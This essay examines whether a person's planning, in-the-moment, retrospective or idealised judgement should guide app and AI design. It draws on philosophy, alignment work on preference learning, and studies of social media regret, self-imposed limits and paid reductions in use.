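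To get further, he has to exclude some choices from the evidence. He could exclude Tuesday's choice because cravings distort it, or Monday's because people can't properly appreciate a reward from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle which to exclude. Their rule is careful but gives little guidance when people regret what they do. Their earlier work on the brain offers a reason to exclude Tuesday's choice, but a designer who sees only clicks will rarely know whether a craving distorted a user's choice.

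### The person looking back

By Wednesday the smoker knows how things turned out, which is a good reason to listen to her. But the pleasure is over and only the harm remains. Suppose a cigarette gave her 10 units of pleasure and caused 3 units of harm. If she ignores past pleasures, she will wish she hadn't smoked it, although it left her 7 units better off. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), calls this general tendency a bias towards the future. Her regret is evidence of a mistake only if she still gives Tuesday's pleasure its full weight. People also misremember and misreport what they felt.

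Later approval can also mislead. Elizabeth Harman, in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), discusses a teenage girl who wants to have a baby now. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she had him. She will be right to be glad, since nobody should expect a mother to wish her son away. But she ought to wait until she can give a child a better start. Her later approval comes from her love for a particular child, who exists only because of the choice. If she had waited, she would have been just as glad that she did.

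The same can happen with software. Someone who spends two years with a companion app and loses touch with her friends may become so attached to it that she is sincerely glad she downloaded it. Her gladness does not show that downloading it was the better choice. Regret can arise in a similar way. A man who joins a strict religious group may come to regret a youth that he enjoyed and that harmed nobody.

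If our choices change what we care about, perhaps we should pick the life we will like once we are living it. Krister Bykvist considers this idea in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He imagines someone who will prefer being single if he marries, and will prefer being married if he stays single. He will regret either choice, so asking which one he would regret doesn't help. Bykvist argues that he should judge each life by how he would feel about it while living it, and ignore how he would have felt about a life he never led.

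Suppose that if he marries, he will rate married life 4 and single life 6, and if he stays single, he will rate single life 1 and married life 9. He would regret staying single more, since he would then rate the other life 8 points higher, compared with 2 points if he married. Under Bykvist's proposal, these gaps don't matter. He should marry because the 4 he would give married life as a husband is higher than the 1 he would give single life as a bachelor.

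This is a sensible answer when both lives are decent, but it becomes dangerous when someone else controls the change. A firm could get a user to rate her life with its app more highly by wearing down her interest in everything else. Philosophers call the general problem adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to people who live in deprivation and come to want only what they can get.

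Critics of the idea reply that adapting is often wise. A musician who loses her hearing and takes up painting has not deceived herself, and she would be right to resent anyone who discounted her new interest. One way to distinguish her from the fox is to ask whether she would keep her preference if she understood how she came to have it. This test relies on a better-informed judgement than her current one.

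### The person who knows more

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt starts with attitudes people already have. He describes two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates it and wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. The unwilling addict's second-order desire explains why he can take the drug and still truthfully say that he is acting against his will.

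Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, so it isn't clear why they should have authority over first-order ones. If they need approval from a third level, the third needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt's answer is that a person can commit decisively to one of their desires, and that this settles the question at every higher level. But many smokers have made no such commitment, and may want to quit in January but be less sure in March.

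The alignment post *Learning (meta-)preferences* turns a version of this idea into a rule for machines, which should treat something as a bias only if the person would, at some level, agree that it is one. If a man procrastinates and wishes he didn't, the machine may discount his procrastination. But if he values the daydreaming that comes with it, that can overrule his wish to stop. The post also warns that a machine could influence which wishes people endorse by choosing what to ask them.

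Peter Railton defines what is good for a person by what a fully informed version of them would want for them, rather than by their present attitudes. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his body and situation and makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he craves milk.

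Michael Smith explains in *Internal Reasons* (1995) that the ideal version of a person has to give advice, not merely set an example. He discusses a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A perfectly rational version of the player would shake the winner's hand. But the real player might hit the winner if he walked over, so a good adviser would tell him to leave the court. Similarly, a perfectly rational smoker might simply stop, but would advise the real one to get nicotine patches and stay away from the pub for a few weeks.

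But an adviser who knows everything relevant may be impossible. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that to compare all the lives a person could lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. She can't know some of these lives together. For example, part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing what life outside offers, and an adviser who has lived outside can't fully recover that. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how she could compare them at the end.

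Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that so much knowledge would change the adviser's character. The smoker could reasonably ask why she should care what someone so different from her wants for her. In a 1996 paper, Rosati suggests that a person's idealised judgement has authority only if she would accept, when thinking about as well as she ordinarily can, that the idealised conditions improve her judgement.

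A designer can largely avoid these objections by idealising less. To advise the smoker, he needs to know what she would think if she understood her risk of cancer, her chance of relapse and the treatments available, which doesn't require her to live every possible life. The objections remain serious for choices such as whether to become a parent or leave a religion, where gaining the relevant knowledge might make her a different person.

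### Against a hidden rational self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject the search for true preferences behind people's choices in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They observe that behavioural economists often treat a person's choices as true preferences plus errors, and expect to find what she really wants by removing the errors. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

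They use the example of Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when it isn't. They imagine someone with Joe's feelings and unlimited powers of reasoning, attention and memory. That person might still feel more drawn to the cake when it is at the front, without making any logical error. If so, there is no fact about what Joe would choose once all his errors were removed, and a cafeteria manager who claims to know what Joe would choose is probably relying on his own opinion about whether Joe should eat cake.

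This is a strong objection to any method that promises a complete list of a person's true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel partly share the worry. They define what is better for a person directly in terms of choice, and Bernheim later defends this by arguing that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties. But once they exclude some choices as mistakes, they need a standard of error that doesn't come from the choices themselves.

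The objection is weaker in the smoker's case. Unlike Joe, she thinks she made a mistake, and she has said so and acted on it for years. A designer who believes her only has to take her judgement about one habit seriously, and doesn't need to assume that she has a perfectly rational self inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden can still answer that a conflict between two of her attitudes doesn't show which one is really hers.

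Sugden's own alternative, in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), is to ask how many opportunities people have and let them decide how to use them. He describes a responsible person who accepts her past, present and future choices as her own, even when they are inconsistent. This approach treats people as adults, but under it a service that makes stopping easier counts only as one more opportunity. Many people trying to stop smoking would say they already have too many opportunities to smoke.

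Paternalism is a separate worry, because even if the smoker's reflective preference is the right standard, it doesn't follow that anyone else may enforce it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him. In his example, if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will fail, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A designer also knows less about the user than she does, and often has a financial interest in how her preferences are interpreted.

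Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein reply in *Nudge* (2008) that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put some food at the front and a feed has to put some post at the top. They want the arrangement to make people better off, as those people themselves judge it, while leaving every option open. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would ask which of a person's judgements that means. Thaler and Sunstein's argument does show that ranking a feed by clicks isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify locking someone out of an app she wants to use unless she asked for the lock. If she did ask, it matters how easily she can change her mind.

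### How alignment researchers take up the question

Existing machine-learning methods already favour some of these standpoints, though their designers may not have intended this. According to an analysis by Carroll and colleagues, summarised in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences a person had early on, when she gave the demonstrations. RLHF favours a later judgement, made after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her now.

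Carroll and colleagues also considered requiring a system's actions to be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets that requirement, so it would often be the recommendation. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is similar in that it doesn't rank two options when the person's choices between them conflict.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences shift with context and with the people around them. Aiming at informed preferences helps when someone lacks facts or hasn't finished thinking, but not when their values really change or when they adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones.

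Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that people would have to agree on. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, helps her make hard choices without claiming to know the answer, and lets her values change without manipulating them. The researchers think RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it. Most people would accept these standards, but they don't settle what an assistant should do when the smoker asks it to order cigarettes. It can respect her autonomy by ordering them or respect her values by mentioning her resolution, and how hard it should press remains unclear.

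Kanwal and Tran keep preferences in the picture but put limits on how a system may change them. One limit is a formal version of reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the system did and how the person changed. θ_T represents her preferences at the final time, T. D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back at T, and it is high if τ could readily have been changed in a way she would prefer. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

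On its own, this condition would fail Harman's test, because the woman attached to her companion app is satisfied at time T. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention. They also require that the system not be expected to make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works poorly in cases such as addiction. If a smoker's baseline is to keep smoking, helping her quit counts as influence, and a strict limit would forbid it.

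The result also depends on T. A smoker might be satisfied five minutes after a cigarette, sorry the next morning and very sorry at sixty. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition is relative to the chosen time, and they leave open how to measure D and how to combine a person's different kinds of preference. A designer who uses the formula has to write down his normative assumptions, but he still has to justify them.

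Before deciding which judgement should count, he should also check that the disagreement is real. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

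On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). People whose answers and models both varied a lot were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most consistent people. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

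The participants in this study had no cravings, and none stood to gain or lose a kidney. Some of the difference between a person's answers from one day to the next may therefore be inconsistency, which a designer should measure before treating every reversal as a conflict between two selves. The study covered only hypothetical choices made by laypeople over a matter of days, so it can't show how often people's values change over years.

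Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers deserve more weight, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

### When each judgement has the stronger claim

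None of the four standpoints should always take priority, but some conditions justify giving one more weight than the others. For a smoker who has tried to quit many times, most of these conditions favour her plan to quit. The conditions can also conflict. Someone who has used a companion app for two years knows more about it than she did before downloading it, but the app has also had that time to influence her.

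| Condition | Stronger claim | Who would reject this, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Information: she lacks a fact that she would want to know | The informed version of her, on that point | Mill, who would tell her the fact and then let her choose |
| Information: only living through the choice could teach her what it is like | The person choosing, or looking back if she remembers it well | Railton, whose ideal adviser has this knowledge vividly without having to make the choice |
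| Stability: she reaches the same judgement on many calm occasions | The person planning beforehand | Sugden, who lets her accept each choice as her own even if they conflict |
| Freedom from influence: the choice or the service produced her later approval | The person before the change, or an informed version of her | Bykvist, who ignores how she would feel about a life she never led |
| Reversibility: she can undo the choice cheaply | The person choosing | Gul and Pesendorfer, for whom a tempting option can cost her something even if she resists it |
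| Harm: the choice does her serious and lasting damage | The person planning beforehand, or an informed version of her | Becker and Murphy, who assume that she has already counted the harm in the full price |

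## Collecting evidence of regret and of attempts to stop

Suppose a woman watches short videos in bed until one in the morning on most nights. The app's designer can see from her watch time that she kept watching, but wants to know whether she is glad she did. Over a month she might say in a survey that she regrets a session, press "show me less" under a video, set a 30-minute limit and override it, delete the app and reinstall it, cancel the paid version, and ask a chatbot how to quit. Each of these actions suggests a conflict but also has other possible explanations.

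| Signal | What it suggests | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret reported straight after a session | She would rather have done something else | The last video annoyed her, or the survey did | Ask again later about the same session |
| Regret reported later | She still thinks so once the pull has passed | She has forgotten the pleasure, or something unlucky happened since | Ask what she intended and knew at the time |
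| "Show me less" | She doesn't want this kind of video | She has already seen this one, or pressed the button by accident | Show her a few similar videos later and see if she presses it again |
| A limit set, then overridden | She planned to use the app less and gave in | She needed the app for something, or the limit was too strict | Ask the next day whether she wants to keep, change or remove it |
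| Deletion, then reinstallation | She tried to stop and relapsed | She needed storage space, or a friend sent her a link | Ask one optional question when she comes back |
| Cancellation | She wants to stop | The price went up, or she moved to a rival | Include "I want to use it less" in the list of reasons |
| A request for help with quitting | She has thought about it and wants to stop | She wants sympathy, or is asking for someone else | Ask what she would like to change, and see if she asks again |

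When a user shows regret or tries to stop, her objection may be to an app's content, its price, or how much she uses it. If she presses "show me less" under a diet video, she may want better videos but just as many of them. If she cancels the paid version, she may object only to the price. Setting a limit or asking for help is stronger evidence that she wants to use the app less.

A missing signal is even harder to interpret. If she doesn't press the button, she may like what she sees, or she may have pressed it once before, noticed no change and given up.

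### Regret about particular sessions

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) followed 17 adults in the United States for a week. Software on their Android phones sampled the times they turned on the screen. Whenever they opened an app during one of those times, they had to choose a reason, such as "communicate or interact with others" or "no specific goal". The software then saved a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 pm the participants looked through the day's screenshots and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they regretted each session. The researchers waited until the evening partly because regret involves comparing what you did with what you could have done, which may take some reflection.

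Across 3,946 app sessions, participants felt the most regret when they had opened an app with no specific goal, less when they had meant to browse social media, less still when they had meant to communicate, and the least when they had meant to get something done. One participant regretted using Facebook less when it was a deliberate break than when it was a way to avoid a task.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit by activity. It agreed with human coders on about 79% of a test sample. Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or on comments. They felt somewhat less regret about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the least about searching and messaging. After the researchers controlled for intention, activity and time spent, the differences in regret between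 apps were not statistically significant, although they came close.

Participants tended to begin on Instagram with messages and posts from accounts they followed, then moved towards recommended posts after about a minute. A designer who knows only how long someone spent on the app therefore misses this change in what they were viewing.

People also often drifted from their plans. In sessions that they opened to communicate, only 37% of the screenshots showed messaging. Of 136 such sessions, 90 included something other than messaging, but even a single screenshot of an advertisement or a notification counted, so serious drifting was probably less common. Drifting did little to increase regret. The average regret rating was 2.87 when people stuck to messaging and 3.02 when they drifted, compared with 3.95 when they had set out to browse. A system that treated every departure from a plan as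 a mistake would flag many sessions that people hardly minded.

The sample was small, and everyone in it had agreed to let researchers see their screen. Participants could delete sessions before sharing them, and may have deleted the ones that embarrassed them most. Few people would want a company to record their screen, but a company that runs a feed already knows which posts it recommended, so it would only have to add the questions.

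In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 participants, mostly undergraduates, wore a cheap smartwatch for a week and got a short survey whenever they left a social media app. They rated 1,445 sessions, with an average regret of 3.46 out of 7. Only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people. The rest was between sessions of the same person, so a designer who asked each user about regret only once would miss most of the variation.

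Participants also said whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. Their answers were about twice as strongly associated with regret as session length was (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). In a model that included both, the coefficient for session length fell to 0.18, while the other barely changed. But people rated their regret and their overstaying in the same survey, and someone who feels bad about a session may be more likely to say that she overstayed. The phone measured session length, so mood could not affect that measurement in the same way, and the true difference between the two associations is probably smaller.

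Regret was also somewhat higher at night, even after the researchers controlled for session length. This fits the idea that people regret a session more when it takes away something they value, such as sleep.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to predict regret before a session began, using only what the phone and watch had recorded by then, such as the time of day, step counts and the previous day's screen time. They counted a session as regretted if its rating was above that person's own median. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random regretted session above a random non-regretted one. Guessing scores .50 and a perfect model scores 1.

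| Data used | People whose other sessions the model had learned from | People new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | .732 | .536 |
| Phone and watch | .740 | .555 |

The watch data improved the predictions very little, and for new people the predictions were barely better than guessing. Even for familiar people, the score may be too optimistic. The researchers divided each person's sessions at random, so the model could learn from some of Thursday's sessions and be tested on others from the same Thursday. Its most useful inputs included the day of the week and the previous day's screen time, which are the same for every session that day. The model may partly have learned that someone had a bad Thursday, which would help less in predicting the next one. The score reached .70 for only 5 of the 19 people with usable watch data.

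Another problem is that a session counts as regretted if its rating is above the user's own median, so someone who rated every session 1 or 2 could still have "regretted" sessions. Predictions like these might justify reminding a user of what she meant to do, but they can't replace asking her.

### Limits, deletions and relapses

Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 16 of their participants, who gave several reasons for overriding time limits. Some dismissed the limit because they were already deep in scrolling. One unblocked YouTube because they needed it for a particular purpose. Another said that being told to stop sometimes made them scroll more, and another said they would have got bored and left if the blocker hadn't appeared. Some got round their limits by reinstalling apps, and one who had switched a limit off found it hard to switch it on again. A designer who saw only that the limit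 was off might think this person no longer wanted it.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied posts about Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. They searched its Reddit forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds and removed irrelevant ones by hand, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

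| What the post described | Posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration with their own use | 60 |
| Asking how to quit | 36 |
| Using it less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities | 18 |
| Leaving because the content filters had made it dull | 17 |
| Quitting and then going back | 15 |

Because the researchers chose posts containing words like "quit", these counts can't show how common relapse is among teenagers who use the service. People who left easily or never wanted to leave had little reason to write such posts.

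The posts are more useful for the reasons people give in them. One teenager had deleted the app "countless times" and always reinstalled it when feeling low. The 17 people who left because of the filters were unhappy with the product, and some might have stayed if the company had removed the filters. Some of those who made friends never decided to quit but lost interest once they had company, so a person can be glad to stop without having tried to.

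Suppose a teenager deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Wednesday. His relapse doesn't show that his wish to stop was weak, as with the smokers who wanted to quit but had little access to treatment. He may find the app very attractive or have nobody else to talk to.

But his attempt doesn't prove that stopping was his settled view either. Like the person who deleted a dating app after a bad evening, he may have acted on impulse. Counting his attempts doesn't help much, because someone who deletes an app ten times and always comes back has also reinstalled it ten times. The designer can learn more from the circumstances. If he deletes it on ordinary afternoons, gives the same reasons each time and asks for help in between, but reinstalls it only when he is miserable, he probably wants to stop. If he deletes it only when he is miserable, he more likely wants to keep using it.

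### Errors in regret

People judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and told some of them what had happened next. Those who were told thought the outcome had been more likely all along than the others did, an effect called hindsight bias. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it ended badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a decision to operate more highly if the patient survived, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases.

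The woman with the videos might not regret Sunday's session until her boss calls an unexpected meeting early on Monday. A designer can reduce this hindsight error by asking her to judge the choice by what she knew on Sunday, but he shouldn't discard everything she learned afterwards. If she is exhausted every Monday, that is a predictable result of staying up, which she may not have taken seriously the night before.

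Her mood also matters, because on a bad day she may regret everything she did, including watching the videos. The designer could also ask how she feels about something ordinary, such as her lunch break. If she regrets that too, her answer about the videos deserves less weight. He can't simply correct for her mood, though, because the videos may have caused it.

People may also answer to make themselves look good. Some will say they regret a session because they think a sensible person would, and others will hide a regret because they are ashamed of what they did. One teenager on the Character.AI forum told nobody how much they used the service because they expected people to judge them. Anonymous answers help, but people may still want to look good to themselves.

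People's regret also changes with time, and it is not clear when it best reflects what they want. Guo and colleagues cite research by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), found a similar change in regrets about self-control. As time passed, people felt less guilty about indulging themselves but increasingly regretted choosing work over pleasure, because they felt they had missed out.

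A survey at 8 pm will therefore tend to record guilt about indulgence while it is fresh. It will miss regret about restraint, because nobody asks the woman about the videos she didn't watch. A designer who used only these answers could help her towards a stricter life than she would later want.

This worry is more plausible for parties and holidays than for an hour of videos from strangers, which few people are likely to regret missing. Regret about indulgence also doesn't always fade. Most smokers regret having started, often many years later, probably because the harm and the habit persist. Asking the same person about the same session several times would show whether her regret lasts, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues had people rate a session twice.

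### Do people mistake habits for addictions?

People may say they are addicted to an app, and want to stop, because they have learned to describe an ordinary habit as an addiction. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood also searched three years of American news and found 4,383 articles containing "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit".

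The article counts don't show that the news caused anyone to feel addicted, but Anderson and Wood also ran an experiment on 824 other Instagram users. As Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) explains, one group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering the questions, and the other only answered the questions. The first group felt less in control of their use and blamed themselves more for it. Asking people about their addiction in a survey may therefore create some of the distress that the survey measures.

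People also use the word "addicted" loosely. A student in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* described herself as addicted to her phone because she constantly worried about keeping it charged. A wish to cut down may also be too common to distinguish one user from another. In *Social media and functional deterioration*, a survey of 526 university students, 89% wanted to spend less time on social media.

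The main reply is that a person can want to break a habit without being addicted. Someone who bites her nails is not an addict, but it would be odd to conclude that she likes biting them. If Anderson and Wood are right that most heavy use is habit, heavy use may even be weaker evidence of what people want, since participants in the screenshot study most regretted opening apps for no particular reason.

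In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) had 95 people choose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok or on Netflix. People were about equally willing to work for either, but they enjoyed TikTok less. In a second experiment, 122 people who called themselves addicted to TikTok were no more willing to work for it than 113 who didn't. This counts against the theory that TikTok affects people the way a drug does, although the evidence that the two groups were equally willing is weak. But if people will work as hard for something they enjoy less, a designer has a reason not to treat their effort as a measure of its value to them.

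The 2% figure also has limits. The people surveyed were 44 on average, and teenagers may differ. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says clinics see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. She adds that the main diagnostic manuals have no category for social media addiction, so any estimate depends on the researcher's questionnaire. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious harm, but not for the vast majority.

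A designer can avoid this dispute by ignoring the label and asking people about particular sessions, which gives them less reason to repeat what they have read. That won't remove the influence completely because, as *Beyond time spent online* points out, people may still judge their own use by what experts and friends say about screen time. People who want to cut down may have got that wish from the news, but it can still be a good one, as many resolutions that start with something people read are.

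### A short protocol

No study has tested the following steps as a whole. They are a reasonable way to apply the evidence so far.

1. **When to ask.** Choose sessions at random, because asking only after long ones assumes that those are the problem. In some of them, ask what the person wants to do as she opens the app. Ask how she feels about the session that evening, and again about the same session a month later. Ask about an overridden limit the next day, when she is no longer trying to get past it.

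2. **How often.** Two or three sessions a week is probably enough for a service with many users. Guo and colleagues asked much more often, but they paid each participant $200 for the study. When combining the answers, give each person equal weight, since a few heavy users can otherwise dominate. One participant supplied about 17% of the sessions that Ahmed and colleagues analysed.

3. **What to say.** Use neutral words and leave out "addicted" and "wasted". A designer could ask, "Knowing what you knew then, would you have spent more time on this, less, or about the same?" Include "don't know" as an answer. Ask about restraint too, for example, "Your limit ended last night's session at eleven. Are you glad it did, or would you rather have carried on?"

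4. **What to do about people who don't answer.** Don't count them as satisfied. First compare them with the people who do answer, using what the service already knows, such as how much they use it and whether they have set limits.

Suppose a service has 100 heavy users and 100 light users. Ten heavy users answer a survey, and six of them regret their last session. Forty light users answer, and eight of them regret theirs. Overall, 14 of the 50 respondents, or 28%, feel regret. But heavy users make up half of all users and only a fifth of respondents. If the designer weights the two groups equally, the estimate is 40%, the average of 60% and 20%.

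This correction works only if the heavy users who answered resemble the heavy users who didn't. Those who didn't answer might be more ashamed of their viewing, or they might be happy with it and too busy watching to answer. With no assumption about the 150 people who didn't answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 82%. To narrow that range, the designer could email a single follow-up question to a random sample of them, perhaps with a small payment.

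People who have deleted the app will never see a survey inside it, and they may include those who regretted using it most. The service could ask people one optional question as they leave.

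## Measuring the gap by experiment

A survey can estimate how many people regret a session, but it gives only a rough idea of how much less they wish they had watched. An experiment can measure the difference in minutes. Researchers give some people, chosen at random, a way to limit their own future use, then measure how far their use falls below everyone else's.

### A simplified example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that x hours of videos in an evening are worth 2x − x²/2 to a woman on reflection. The first hour is worth 1.5, the second 0.5 and the third −0.5, so she would plan to watch for 2 hours. When the evening comes, temptation makes every hour seem worth 1 more, and she chooses as if x hours were worth 3x − x²/2, which is highest at 3 hours.

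She therefore watches for 3 hours instead of 2, so a third of her use is excess. By her own reflective standard, 3 hours are worth 1.5 and 2 hours are worth 2, so she loses half a unit. A charge of 1 per hour would cancel the temptation and bring her back to 2 hours. But she would also pay 2 units, so she would end up worse off unless she got the money back.

Her neighbour also watches for 3 hours, but to him x hours really are worth 3x − x²/2.

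| | The woman | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours watched | 3 | 3 |
| Hours watched if each costs 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit they would set for themselves in advance | 2 hours | None |
| Value of an offer to pay 1 for each hour below 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the price doesn't distinguish the woman from the neighbour, because both respond in the same way. Either would earn 1 from the offer in the last row by cutting an hour. The neighbour would lose an hour he values at 0.5, so the offer is worth only 0.5 to him. The woman would earn the same money and also get rid of an hour she would rather not watch. If she foresees the temptation, she should prefer the offer to a fixed payment of 1.

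### Paying people to use less, and letting them limit themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used both tests. In spring 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Every participant installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day at the start. The researchers call this social media use, although 44 of those minutes were web browsing.

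They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. They announced the offer three weeks before it began and kept measuring use for six weeks after it ended.

| Three-week period | Change in daily use compared with people who got no offer |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payments | −5 minutes |
| During the payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
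| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

People kept using these apps less after the payments for doing so ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. They seem to have known about the habit, since their forecasts of how long the effect would last were about right, but they hardly prepared for the payments. In Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, someone who knows that a reward for using less is coming will start to cut down early, to make the later reduction easier. The researchers calculated that such a person would have used the apps 16 minutes less per day in the period just before the payments began. In the last half of that period, participants used them about 2 minutes less per day.

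Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app. New or changed limits took effect the next day. When people reached that day's limit, some could add time immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes first, and some could not add any. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% of this group set one at some point that was tight enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though about 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone.

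The researchers also asked people to predict their own use and offered a reward of up to $5 for accuracy. Just before each prediction, a survey reminded them how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. Participants with neither the payment nor the tool still used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted. The gap was only 4%, but they underestimated their use in every survey. This suggests that most people foresee most, but not all, of their temptation.

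### From 24 minutes to 31%

To put a price on temptation, Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day. In its first three weeks, the limit tool cut it by 24.3 minutes. If use falls in proportion to its price, a charge that had the same effect as the tool would be

$2.50 × 24.3 / 55.9 = $1.09 an hour

This corresponds to the charge of 1 in the simplified example. The researchers assume the limit tool removes all temptation, so $1.09 is their estimate of how strongly an hour on these apps tempts people beyond the value they saw in it beforehand.

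The 24 minutes are about 16% of use. The rest of the 31% comes from habit. If temptation makes someone use an app more this month, she will want it more next month as well. The effects that remained after the payments ended imply that each extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 of a minute in the next, 0.10 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those additional minutes strengthen the habit further, so the long-run effect is

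24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the original 153 gives 31%.

The experiment measured the 16%, but the doubling to 31% is a projection that depends on the model. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

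The reduction people said they wanted falls between the two figures. At the start, 42% thought they used their smartphone the right amount, and almost everyone else thought they used it too much. Those who thought they used it too much wanted to cut their use by an average of 34%, or roughly 20% across all participants. The question covered all smartphone use, so the comparison is loose, but it makes a gap of between a sixth and a third seem plausible.

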